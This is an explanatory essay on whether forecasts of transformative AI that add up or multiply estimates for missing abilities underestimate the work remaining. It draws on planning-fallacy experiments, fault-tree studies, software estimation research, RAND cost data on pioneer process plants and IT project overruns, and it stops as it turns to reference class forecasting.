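# Do forecasts that break AI progress into parts underestimate the work that remains?

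## What it means to forecast AI by its parts

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate when machines will reach some stated level of ability, such as doing most paid work as well as people do. Nobody can measure the remaining distance directly, so many forecasters break it into parts. They list the abilities, tasks or inputs that current systems lack, estimate each one, and combine the estimates into a date or a probability. Such a forecast is called *decomposition-based*. Critics argue that some of the work becomes apparent only after people start on it, so the list is always too short and the dates are too early.

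Someone planning to repaint a bedroom allows one hour to move the furniture, one to fill the cracks, one to tape the edges and five for two coats of paint, eight hours in total. Then the old paint comes off with the tape, and the bare plaster underneath needs a primer that she doesn't own. All four of her estimates may have been right. The furniture, cracks, tape and coats are *listed items*, the parts she named and estimated. The loose paint is a *hidden subproblem*, which is work that the job turns out to need and that no listed item covers.

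When forecasters break AI progress into parts, the end point is often *transformative AI*. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit the definition to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is widely deployed and when it visibly affects society. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be correct.

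A forecast is *optimistic* if it puts the arrival of transformative AI too early and *pessimistic* if it puts it too late, whether or not anyone would welcome the arrival. For example, someone who dreads transformative AI and expects it next year has made an optimistic forecast if it takes twenty years to arrive.

### The inside view and the planning fallacy

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. They knew how many chapters they had to write and how long the first two had taken. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert,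 how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't recall any that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He had known this when he wrote down an estimate close to everyone else's. The book took eight more years. The early chapters had been the easy ones, and nobody had allowed for divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies.

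Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called the team's method the *inside view*, which means estimating from the details of the project itself. Fox's answer took the *outside view*, which starts from how similar past projects turned out. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) tied the inside view to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take even when similar tasks have overrun. They observed it in scientists, writers and engineers who estimate repairs to power stations, and found that it often persists even where people are penalized for underestimating.

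Their explanation applies to lists. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent risks of 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and people don't work this out intuitively. Planners who add a margin for slippage rarely add enough, because they adjust from the original figure and stay too close to it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) make the general point in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that the inside view anchors predictions on plans and scenarios, which leads to overly optimistic forecasts.

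The obvious remedy is to look up similar cases, but there may be none for AI. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukemia will be found. For such problems, they suggested comparing a different quantity. The costs of developing different technologies can't sensibly be compared, but one can compare the percentages by which the projects went over budget. Similarly, an AI forecaster has no earlier case of transformative AI to consult, but can check how far the planners of other new and difficult projects missed their estimates.

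### Four ways to combine the parts

One way to forecast AI by its parts is to add up the times needed to close the remaining gaps, so that T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ. The core of the timeline model behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is a sum of this kind, reduced to account for the help that AI itself gives researchers. Adding can mislead even when the list of gaps is complete. Forecasters usually give a median for each gap, the value with even odds on either side, and the sum of the medians is generally not the median of the total. Suppose that each of three independent tasks has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking four. The medians add up to three months, but all three tasks go quickly only 22% of the time, and the median total is six months. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman adds medians in this way to summarise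 the scenario, and warns in a footnote that the procedure is probably not valid.

Other forecasters name the steps that must all happen by some date and multiply their probabilities. For three steps, the rule is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten such probabilities, for events ranging from the invention of suitable algorithms to the avoidance of wars and depressions, and got 0.4%. This method produces a probability instead of a date, but a forecaster whose probabilities are too low for every year will also predict too late an arrival date.

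A different approach compares a growing input, usually computation, with the amount required. Forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when developers will have that much. They count better algorithms either as a cut in the requirement or as a multiplier on the input; computation times algorithmic efficiency is called *effective compute*. Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, brings together three people who take such models seriously: Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch. If the input now stands at C and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches the requirement R after log(R/C) / log(g) years. Sarma and colleagues report that training computation for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. At fivefold growth, the input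 would reach a thousand times today's level in 4.3 years, and a requirement ten times larger still would add only 1.4 years. When growth is this fast, even a large error in the requirement changes the forecast date little. But fast growth does not help with an ability that more computation does not bring, and Erdil gave only even odds that a model of this kind captures most of what matters.

Finally, forecasters can divide the goal into separate tasks or jobs and assess each one using expert judgment or a scoring method. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) highlight the work of the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, who assessed hundreds of occupations and projected that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation in the coming decades. If the goal is to automate every task on the list, the forecast date is the latest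 of the dates for the individual tasks, T = max(t₁, …, tₙ).

### Why a list of parts might come out too short

The critics start by arguing that forecasters overlook some of what AI can't do. Newman, who helped build the program that became Google Docs, writes in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that people more readily notice what AI does than what it doesn't do. Some of the missing abilities also lack good names. Workers use them a little at a time throughout the day, so they never appear on a to-do list, and a forecaster who works from such lists will miss them.

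The next claim is that work on the visible problems uncovers more. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses his own record as an example. Developers kept solving what he had thought were the last bottlenecks to AGI, including general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, but they still had nothing that could automate 95% of knowledge work. He expects to be naming further missing pieces in 2030. This pattern alone doesn't show how late a forecast will be. If each piece of work reveals further work a fifth its size, which reveals a fifth as much again, and so on, the total is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times the listed amount. If the fraction is a half, the total is double the listed amount. The work never ends only if each problem reveals another at least as large. Critics who point to the steady arrival of new problems still need to estimate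 how large those problems are.

For these forecasts to underestimate the remaining work, the items they miss must also add work on balance, and some surprises reduce it. Cotra said in the 2023 dialogue that the biggest change in her updated forecast was that she no longer expected developers to need an intensive extra stage of training to teach a system how to learn. It seems safe to say that surprises mostly add time when building a house or writing a textbook. This is less clear for research, where a good idea can remove several items at once.

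Forecasters disagree about the last claim, that nothing else in the forecast makes up for the omissions. Erdil told Kokotajlo that his dates left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that a job takes longer than expected even after one allows for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the law is the planning fallacy, and that it applies to people who imagine a series of steps, not to people who extend a trend. Nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for surprises. That seems right, because chip engineers ran into unforeseen problems for decades and the slope already includes the resulting delays. But extending a trend accounts for such delays only while the trend measures what the forecaster wants to predict.

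Kokotajlo also said that he had already made this correction. He could easily picture the arrival in 2025, and had doubled the wait to reach a median of 2027. He would accept adding a few more years but not fifteen, whereas he thought Cotra and Erdil wanted to apply a multiplier over decades. Their median forecasts for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. One of the AI 2027 forecasters conceded more in a reply to Newman's critique, saying that the group's method probably had a bias that needed correcting, to the extent that it resembled planning.

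Some errors make forecasts too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that forecasters who extrapolate from AI's present abilities will badly underestimate the pace and breadth of progress, because most future economic gains will come from tasks that AI cannot yet perform. If AI speeds up AI research, the work that forecasts miss may also take less time, even as the amount of work grows.

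### When a missing part makes the date too late

Suppose a forecaster lists five gaps of six months each and adds them up to predict arrival in 30 months. If she has missed a sixth gap that takes eight months, the true figure is 38 months. No gap takes negative time, so leaving one out can only make the total too small. A forecast that waits for the slowest task can also only be made too early by leaving out a task, and only if the missing task is slower than all the others.

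Suppose another forecaster names four steps, gives each a 50% chance, and multiplies to get 6%. She has overlooked a route that needs none of the four steps and has an independent 20% chance of working. The true probability is 1 − (0.94 × 0.80), or 25%. Her estimate is about a quarter of that, and the date she forecasts is too late.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the example of statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had named six stages and given Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never had to take place. Silver's probabilities for the later stages were also too low given that Trump had already survived four. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, which make the product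 of a long chain very low. Ten steps at 95% give 60%, while ten steps at 80% give 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to get a low answer. They listed two errors to look for, overlooking parallel paths and not conditioning each probability enough on the earlier steps, and judged that they had made neither.

So the direction of the bias tends to depend on the form of the forecast. People who add up the time needed to close each gap are following one path, so they mostly overlook further gaps, and their totals come out too short. People who multiply the probabilities of steps they consider necessary mostly overlook ways around those steps, which makes their probabilities too low. The opposite errors are possible, since someone adding gaps can miss a shortcut and someone multiplying probabilities can forget a required step. Forecasts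 based on a growing input can err in either direction, depending on whether the forecaster missed a requirement or a source of growth.

### Telling a bias from a miss

A *bias* is an error that leans the same way across many forecasts by the same method. A single forecast, good or bad, can't show whether a method is biased. The textbook took eight years, close to Fox's figures, but Kahneman calls the match a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. A forecaster who gives *80% intervals*, ranges that she thinks have an 80% chance of containing the true value, should expect to miss one time in five. If early and late errors were equally likely, ten forecasts by one method would all prove too early only about once in a thousand times, so chance would be a poor explanation for such a run. But AI forecasters read one another and share assumptions, so ten of their forecasts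 may amount to only two or three independent ones.

The choice of comparison also matters when judging a forecast. Comparing it with the outcome shows whether the date was early, but not whether splitting the job caused the error, because the same person might have guessed even earlier for the job as a whole. Testing that requires a whole-task guess to set beside the sum of the parts, and psychologists have run experiments that compare the two. Past projects show how far such estimates usually miss, but someone has to choose which projects count. Kahneman and Tversky describe the trade-off for a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a novel. All hardcover novels make a large class that may be too mixed to tell him much, while the same author's earlier books are a closer comparison but may not cover the range of sales the new book could have.

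Transformative AI has not arrived yet, so no one can score forecasts of it against the outcome. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues polled a panel of forecasting and AI specialists in repeated rounds, and the panel ranked how to validate partially resolved forecasts among the highest priorities. People can score intermediate predictions, such as a test result by a certain year, an amount of computation, or the length of task that an AI can complete. Some of these have been accurate. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a machine would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997, without listing any abilities that machines still lacked.

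A forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still put the arrival of transformative AI years too early. Patel observes that AI models have become more impressive at the pace predicted by people who expect transformative AI soon, but more useful at the pace predicted by people who expect it later.

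## Experiments on estimating a job part by part

Whether splitting a job into parts helps depends on how far off people are when they estimate the whole job at once. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their honors theses. The 33 who finished while the researchers were keeping records had predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5. The other four were still not done two semesters later, so the average understates the delay. The students had also predicted how long they would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 49 days, and more than half of the students took even longer than that worst-case prediction.

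The same thing happened with smaller jobs. Another 104 students named jobs they meant to finish within a week, such as an essay or a bicycle repair. They expected the schoolwork to take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. They expected the other jobs to take 5.0 days, but they took 9.2. They felt 74% certain of meeting their dates for schoolwork, but 37% met them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest. Buehler and colleagues also recorded students thinking aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. Plans for the assignment made up 71% of their thoughts, possible obstacles 3% and past problems 1%.

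A further experiment tested ways to correct the bias. In it, 123 students had to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who simply predicted when they would finish gave times that were 1.3 days too early on average. Those who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished still gave times a day too early. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe a plausible way in which this assignment would be finished at their usual time. These students finished later than predicted about as often as earlier, but their predictions were still typically off by nearly two days, as in the other groups.

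These students misjudged when they would finish, which is different from misjudging how much work was left. An hour's tutorial takes a week because people do other things first, not because it contains hidden work. Overlooked work may explain part of the delay to the theses, but we can't tell how much from the thesis survey. The error also depends on who makes the prediction. When students predicted when somebody else would finish the tutorial, their predictions were 1.7 days too late on average. An AI forecaster who works at a leading company is somewhat like a student predicting when they will finish their own thesis, while an outsider is closer to the students who predicted for others.

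### Why splitting lengthens an estimate

Psychologists have tested two ways of splitting a job into parts. In *unpacking*, people list or read some of the parts and then estimate the whole job. In full *decomposition*, they estimate each part and add up the estimates. Forecasters do the same when they add up the times needed to close the gaps in AI's abilities.

Kruger and Evans (2004) asked some people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping, and asked others to list everyone they planned to buy gifts for before answering. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas report in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* that the people who made a list predicted they would need longer. Kruger and Evans concluded that people don't think through a task with many parts in enough detail unless prompted.

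They took the idea from a theory about probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

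P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A covers two cases, A₁ and A₂, then naming them separately brings to mind at least as much evidence as the general description does:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose "the patient died of a disease" has a support of 6 and "the patient died in an accident" has a support of 4. The judged probability of disease is 60%. If the question instead mentions cancer, heart disease and other diseases, with supports of 4, 3 and 2, disease has a total support of 9 and its judged probability rises to 69%, although the event is the same. Applied to time, support theory implies that a task seems longer when someone spells out its parts, and that a part nobody mentions will add very little to the estimate.

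Spelling out the parts doesn't always have this effect. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long it would take to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. Students who got no reminder of the parts estimated 8.5 minutes on average. When the question mentioned special phonetic characters "among other things", the average was 12.7 minutes. When it mentioned italics and boldface instead, the average was 6.2 minutes, so reminding students of quick parts made the whole job seem quicker.

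They saw a similar effect when 101 students imagined preparing for a date. The average estimate was 58 minutes without a reminder, 74 with a reminder about taking off jogging clothes, and 49 with a reminder about putting on the chosen outfit. Reminders of obvious steps, such as taking a shower, made no reliable difference. The researchers think that a partial list narrows people's attention to the listed parts, and that people then judge everything else in light of them. Earlier experiments on probability had given a similar result. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease, although "any other disease" covers everything the list leaves out.

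Nobody in the Trento experiments carried out the task, so the experiments can't show which estimates were most accurate. The students also read lists written by the researchers, whereas Kruger and Evans had people write their own, as forecasters do. For forecasters, I would conclude only that a list can make a job look shorter if its items happen to be the easy ones.

Estimating every part of a task separately has a more consistent effect. In three experiments, people allocated more time in total to the separate parts of a task than to the same task as a whole, which psychologists call the *segmentation effect*. Whether this helped depended on whether people already overestimated or underestimated the time. For one set of small office jobs, such as delivering letters and proofreading, the estimates for several jobs together were 2% and 5% too high, and the sums of separate estimates were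 9% and 10% too high. For another set, the estimates for the jobs together were 13% and 26% too low, but the sums of separate estimates were only 0% and 8% too low.

The extra time in a split estimate probably doesn't come from people rounding every small job up to the next five minutes, because the effect was still there when they marked their answers on a line instead of giving a number. It may come from people overestimating short tasks. In separate laboratory experiments, they mostly overestimated tasks that took between about 30 seconds and four minutes. If so, the extra time comes from the small size of the parts and would be there even if the estimator had thought of nothing new. An AI forecaster whose parts each take six months or several years shouldn't count on the same extra time.

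Later work also suggests that unpacking does not reliably help. Across five studies in a doctoral thesis, *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher found that unpacking lengthened estimates less for tasks in the distant future than for tasks coming up soon, because people think of distant tasks more abstractly. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to unpack a to-do list or not and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. On a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened estimates only when people attributed the uncertainty to chance (*aleatory* uncertainty) and not to gaps in their own knowledge. There is much stronger evidence that people underestimate how long tasks take. *Backward planning*, a paper on planning a task from its end to its beginning, reviews research on personal, academic and work-related tasks that people expected to finish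 sooner than they did.

### What people allow for the parts a list leaves out

Most of these experiments vary how people describe a job, but don't show how people account for the parts that nobody describes. A study of *fault trees* tests this more directly. Engineers draw a fault tree to work out how a system could fail, with the failure at the top, the main kinds of cause below it, and more specific causes under each of those.

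*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reprints experiments from 1978 that used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each branch. They put 7.8 in "all other problems" when they saw the full tree.

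Other people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which people with the full tree had assigned 39 of every 100 failures. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 but rose only to 14.0. In a third version, without the battery, fuel and engine branches, it should have risen to 61.1 but reached only 22.7. So people moved between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the missing failures to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics also gave too little to "all other problems" when they saw a shortened tree. A branch also seemed more important when Fischhoff and colleagues drew it as two separate branches, as support theory predicts.

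Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the same shortfall in "all other problems". People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a bad starter under "battery" because both are electrical (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

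How much an omission distorts a forecast depends on why people overlook it. Trust in someone else's list can't mislead a forecaster who writes her own list of missing AI abilities, though it can mislead her readers. Ambiguity would make an omission less harmful, because a forecaster who defines "long-term planning" loosely may already have allowed time for a related problem she never named. If the cause is availability, meaning that the missing work didn't come to mind, her total includes no time for it.

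A forecast of time is also more vulnerable to omissions than a judgment about a broken car. The car's possible failures had to add up to 100, so whatever people didn't assign to "all other problems" went elsewhere in the tree. A duration has no total fixed in advance, so time that nobody assigns to a part is missing from the estimate. For example, a planner might list 53 days of a job that takes 100. If she adds an allowance for everything else in the same proportion as the people who saw the first shortened tree, she plans for about 62 days. Nobody has shown that people allow for missing time in exactly this proportion, but the example shows that a forecast can include a row for unknown items and still make it much too small. The same could be true of forecasts such as AI 2027's, whose list has a row for "other gaps".

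One remedy is a better list of the job's parts. In one comparison, estimates were 10% too low on average for projects whose planners used a checklist and 38% too low for projects whose planners didn't. Organizations that use checklists may also be better at planning in other ways, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. Planners can also only write a checklist for a kind of work that people have done before.

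### Software teams that estimate from the top or the bottom

Software developers have argued for decades about estimating a job part by part. A *bottom-up* estimate adds up the estimates for a project's activities. A *top-down* estimate starts from the whole project, often by comparing it with an earlier one, and then divides the total among the activities.

Jørgensen (2004) compared estimating a project as a whole (top-down) with estimating its parts and adding them up (bottom-up). Seven teams of professionals from a large international IT consultancy each estimated one project top-down and another bottom-up while he recorded their discussions on video. Top-down estimates seemed to be accurate only when somebody on the team could recall a very similar finished project. Otherwise, he recommended the bottom-up method. This is suggestive evidence at most, because there were only seven teams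 and each used the two methods on different projects.

The hours a similar project took include the work that nobody had foreseen, so a team that starts from that figure doesn't need to guess what the surprises will be. One software team had already produced an estimate when its leader asked an experienced developer about similar projects. He recalled spending at least 40,000 work hours on them, and said that about a quarter had failed completely and that more than half of the effort in every project had gone on unexpected events. The team realized that its estimate was far too optimistic. If he was right, even a perfect estimate of the foreseeable work would have covered less than half of the total.

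Comparing a new project with a single earlier one can also mislead. A large government organization finished a software project on plan, with exceptionally skilled people and unusually high productivity, and used the hours from that project as the estimate for a similar one. The new project went more like a normal one. It ran far over budget and schedule, and the organization had to cut its scope.

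AI forecasters have no finished transformative AI project to recall, and Jørgensen recommends that software teams in that situation estimate from the bottom up. The lack of a precedent is therefore a reason to split the problem into parts, but also a reason to doubt that the list of parts is complete. Forecasters who rely on an overall impression instead have no similar case to base it on either.

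Even with a complete list of parts, bottom-up estimates aren't reliably better. In one study of software tasks, estimates made part by part were higher on average and less accurate than estimates of the whole tasks. In *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) asked programming students to estimate their own working time on entire projects and on the subtasks within them, giving a range of possible times with probabilities attached. The students were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, but their most consistent mistake was overconfidence. Nearly half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of their ranges, where about 2% should have fallen if the students had judged their uncertainty well. Splitting the projects into subtasks didn't make the ranges more realistic, and neither did changing the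 wording or order of the questions.

People also make mistakes when they add the parts up. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, found that professionals with experience in estimation gave totals that didn't fit their own estimates of the individual tasks, because they added numbers that can't simply be added. Only expected values (averages) can be added that way, so a sum of most likely times can mislead in the same way as a sum of medians.

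Adding cautious figures causes the opposite error. Take ten independent tasks, each with a 75% chance of taking two days and a 25% chance of taking four. If the planner allows four days for every task to be safe, the total is 40 days, but the chance that the job takes that long is about one in a million. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that people who add estimates this way can get totals that are too low or too high, and ranges for the total that are far too wide. So a forecaster can make the range too narrow by being overconfident about each part, or too wide by adding the ends of the parts' ranges. In an AI forecast, either mistake changes the probability assigned to the years soon after the central date, even when the list of parts is complete.

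### How much a missing item costs

Splitting a job into parts usually makes an estimate less optimistic than a guess at the whole, but leaving out some of the parts reduces or eliminates that gain. In the office experiment where people guessed too low, the joint estimates averaged about 80% of the time the jobs took, and the sums of separate estimates averaged about 96%. As a rough calculation, if the same held for a larger job but the list of parts was incomplete, the sum would be closer to the truth until about a sixth of the work was missing. Beyond that, the joint estimate would be closer. These figures come from a single set of small jobs and will differ elsewhere, but the reasoning is general.

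The experiments provide little evidence about how large the missing share would be for AI. Nearly all of them used small, familiar jobs, such as shopping, formatting a page or writing a short program, and even the software professionals were estimating a kind of work they had done before. Unpacking a job can remind people of something they know but forgot, such as a cousin left off a Christmas list, but it can't reveal a research problem that nobody has met yet. Better evidence about that kind of omission comes from projects that were new to the people planning them, including the first plants of a new type, whose builders recorded both their expected and actual spending.

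## Cost records of first-of-a-kind plants, large projects and the Human Genome Project

In the late 1970s, the US Department of Energy hired RAND to find out why cost estimates for synthetic fuel plants kept rising. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) gathered more than 400 pieces of information on each of 44 process plants, which turn raw materials into products such as chemicals, fuels or metals. Thirty-four companies had built the plants in the United States and Canada, at an average cost of $175 million in 1980 dollars. Most were *pioneer* plants, meaning they used some technology that nobody had used commercially before, and a few were standard plants included for comparison.

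For 40 of the plants, the researchers could compare the final cost with a total of 106 estimates that engineers had made along the way. To isolate errors about the plant itself, they first removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and deliberate changes to what the plant would produce.

| When engineers made the estimate | Error they usually expected | Average estimate as a share of final cost | Number of estimates |
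|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | ±40% | 49% | 7 |
| Early in defining the plant | ±30% | 62% | 18 |
| Plant defined, detailed design about to start | ±20% | 78% | 30 |
| Design at least 30% complete | ±10% | 83% | 27 |
| Design nearly complete | ±5% | 93% | 24 |

A plant that ended up costing $100 million typically had a first estimate of about $49 million. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only seven estimates, which varied a lot, but the pattern across the stages is steady. Even when the design was nearly complete, the average estimate fell short of the final cost by more than the usual margin of error. People in the industry tended to blame inflation, regulators and bad luck, but these together accounted for only about a quarter of the total shortfall.

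### Why the estimates of new plants were too low

Merrow and his co-authors fitted an equation to the 106 estimates. In rounded form it is

estimate / final cost = 1.12 − 0.0030N − 0.021I − 0.011S + 0.0011C − dD.

N is the percentage of the estimated cost that is for technology new to commercial use. I is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble the developers had with impurities building up in the process. S is the number of linked steps in the plant, and C is the percentage of three checklist items, such as land cost, that the estimate covered. D is a rating of project definition, from 2 for a fully defined project to 8 for one with no site and no engineering. Its weight, d, is 0.040 for a process that developers have proved near commercial scale and 0.064 for one still in research.

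Suppose a six-step plant has an estimate that includes one of the three checklist items. If half the plant's cost is in new technology, impurities are a moderate problem (3), the process is still in research and the project is barely defined (7), the equation predicts that the estimate will cover 43% of the final cost. The prediction rises to 101% if the plant uses only proven technology, has no impurity problem and is fully defined. The equation accounts for 83% of the variation among the estimates, but several estimates often came from the same plant, and a fit to past plants doesn't prove what caused the errors.

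The researchers' explanation resembles the critics' argument about AI forecasts. Designers of a new process identify some uncertainties early, study them and budget for them, but they notice other problems only when the design is further along. They may then find, for example, that the plant needs another unit to remove impurities or a more expensive alloy that resists corrosion. Merrow and colleagues observed that such changes nearly always raised the cost. When details were missing, estimators also left out items or assumed an ideal building site.

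The evidence that omitted items caused the shortfall is more indirect than the evidence about new technology. Estimates that covered more of the three checklist items were more accurate, but the full checklist had over twenty items, and none of the others helped to predict the error. The researchers suspected that the three items only indicated how detailed an estimate was. Their data can't separate the cost of unlisted work from the cost of listed work that was priced too low.

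Many plants also produced less than planned after they were built. Companies usually assumed that a plant would produce at least 85% of its design capacity once it was running properly. In the second six months after start-up, 22 of the 43 plants with production records fell short of that, and the average for all 43 was 72%. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, while the rest averaged 66%. Each new step lowered output by about ten percentage points of design capacity, but adding proven steps made no difference. If the same is true of AI forecasts, the total number of gaps matters less than the number that nobody has closed before in any form.

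### How much planners set aside for surprises

Project budgets usually include a *contingency*, which is money for costs that planners expect but can't itemize. It plays the same role as "all other problems" in the fault-tree experiments, and it also tends to be too small. Hollmann writes in *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* that companies typically allow 5–10% on large process-industry projects, but would have needed 31% on average for an even chance of staying within budget. Even with contingency included, these projects overran their budgets by a median of 21%, and one in ten overran by more than 70%.

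Hollmann, a cost consultant, attributes part of the problem to a common way of calculating the contingency allowance. Estimators give each line of the budget a low and a high value, and a computer simulates thousands of possible totals. According to research he cites, this produces an allowance of about 9% almost regardless of how risky the project is, because the ranges cover only uncertainty about lines already in the budget. An AI forecaster who gives every listed gap a wide range and simulates the total could make the same mistake. The forecast would look suitably uncertain but include no time for gaps that aren't on the list.

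Some companies also told the RAND team that managers had rejected estimates as too high, and that estimators had then deliberately cut the contingency allowance and made more hopeful assumptions. The reduced estimates were routinely further from the final cost than the originals, which had usually been too low already. Merrow and his co-authors dropped these cases from their analysis, so the averages in the table leave out some particularly bad estimates.

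More recent guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute and the US Department of Energy base the allowance on how mature the technology is. *Toward improved cost guidelines for advanced low-carbon technologies* (Rubin, Berghout and colleagues, 2021) reproduces these guidelines, which recommend adding at least 40% for a new concept with little data, 20–35% once a small pilot plant has run, and no more than 10% for a process in commercial use. The companies in the RAND study would have had to add a little over 100% to make up the average shortfall in their research-stage estimates. That figure isn't fully comparable with the guidelines' percentages, which apply to the new equipment, because planners add other allowances for the rest of the project. The 2021 paper also suggests adding up to 20% more for parts that nobody has combined before, although the RAND team found no reliable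 link between new combinations of proven steps and cost growth.

Smaller projects show the opposite bias. Hollmann reports that those run by individual plants tend to finish slightly under budget. An engineer with many short projects can't spend weeks asking for more money, so she adds a cushion to each budget. Planners of large projects, though, may lose approval if their estimate is too high. Part of the record therefore reflects planners' incentives, and an AI forecaster with no project to get approved may not share their bias.

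### A typical IT project and the extreme ones

In 2002 the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and two co-authors compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects and found that nine in ten had cost more than forecast. Rail projects overran by an average of 45% and roads by 20%.

Flyvbjerg's data on information technology (IT) projects look different. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The dataset includes both an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 of them. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project cost exactly its estimate, and underruns were about as common as overruns. A few extreme projects raised the average, including one with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000.

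Of the 4,677 projects, 495 cost more than twice their estimate, or about 11%. In an *Author's clarification* (2023), the researchers explained that the 26.5% in their original paper was the share among the 1,870 projects that had overrun. Beyond a doubling, they found that the overruns follow a *power law*, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If X is the actual cost divided by the estimate, their fit implies that

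P(X > x, given X > 2) = (x/2)^−1.3.

For x = 10 this gives 12%, so about one in eight of the projects that cost more than double their estimate would cost over ten times it. The tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, so a larger sample could give a very different average. Schedule overruns, measured on the 962 projects with known planned and actual durations, had a thinner tail. An earlier paper, *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier), likewise described one project in six as an extreme case, with an average overrun of 200% in cost but almost 70% in time. Corrections based on cost overruns may therefore be too large for forecasts of dates.

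To explain the extreme cases, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors simulated a 300-component system in which one component overruns and passes the extra cost to every component that depends on it. The totals roughly followed a power law. But the researchers chose the pattern of connections, including one component linked to 75 others, so the simulation shows a possible mechanism but doesn't establish that real projects work this way.

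Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues contacted agreed to share records, and the data leave out projects that were abandoned before completion. The researchers argue that their figures therefore understate the problem, partly because firms that track their costs are probably better at controlling them. They also measured overruns against the budget in the final business case, and the RAND table shows how much error a comparison misses when it starts from a late estimate.

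### Correcting a forecast with past projects

*Reference class forecasting* puts the outside view into practice by using records like these to correct forecasts. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first practical use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

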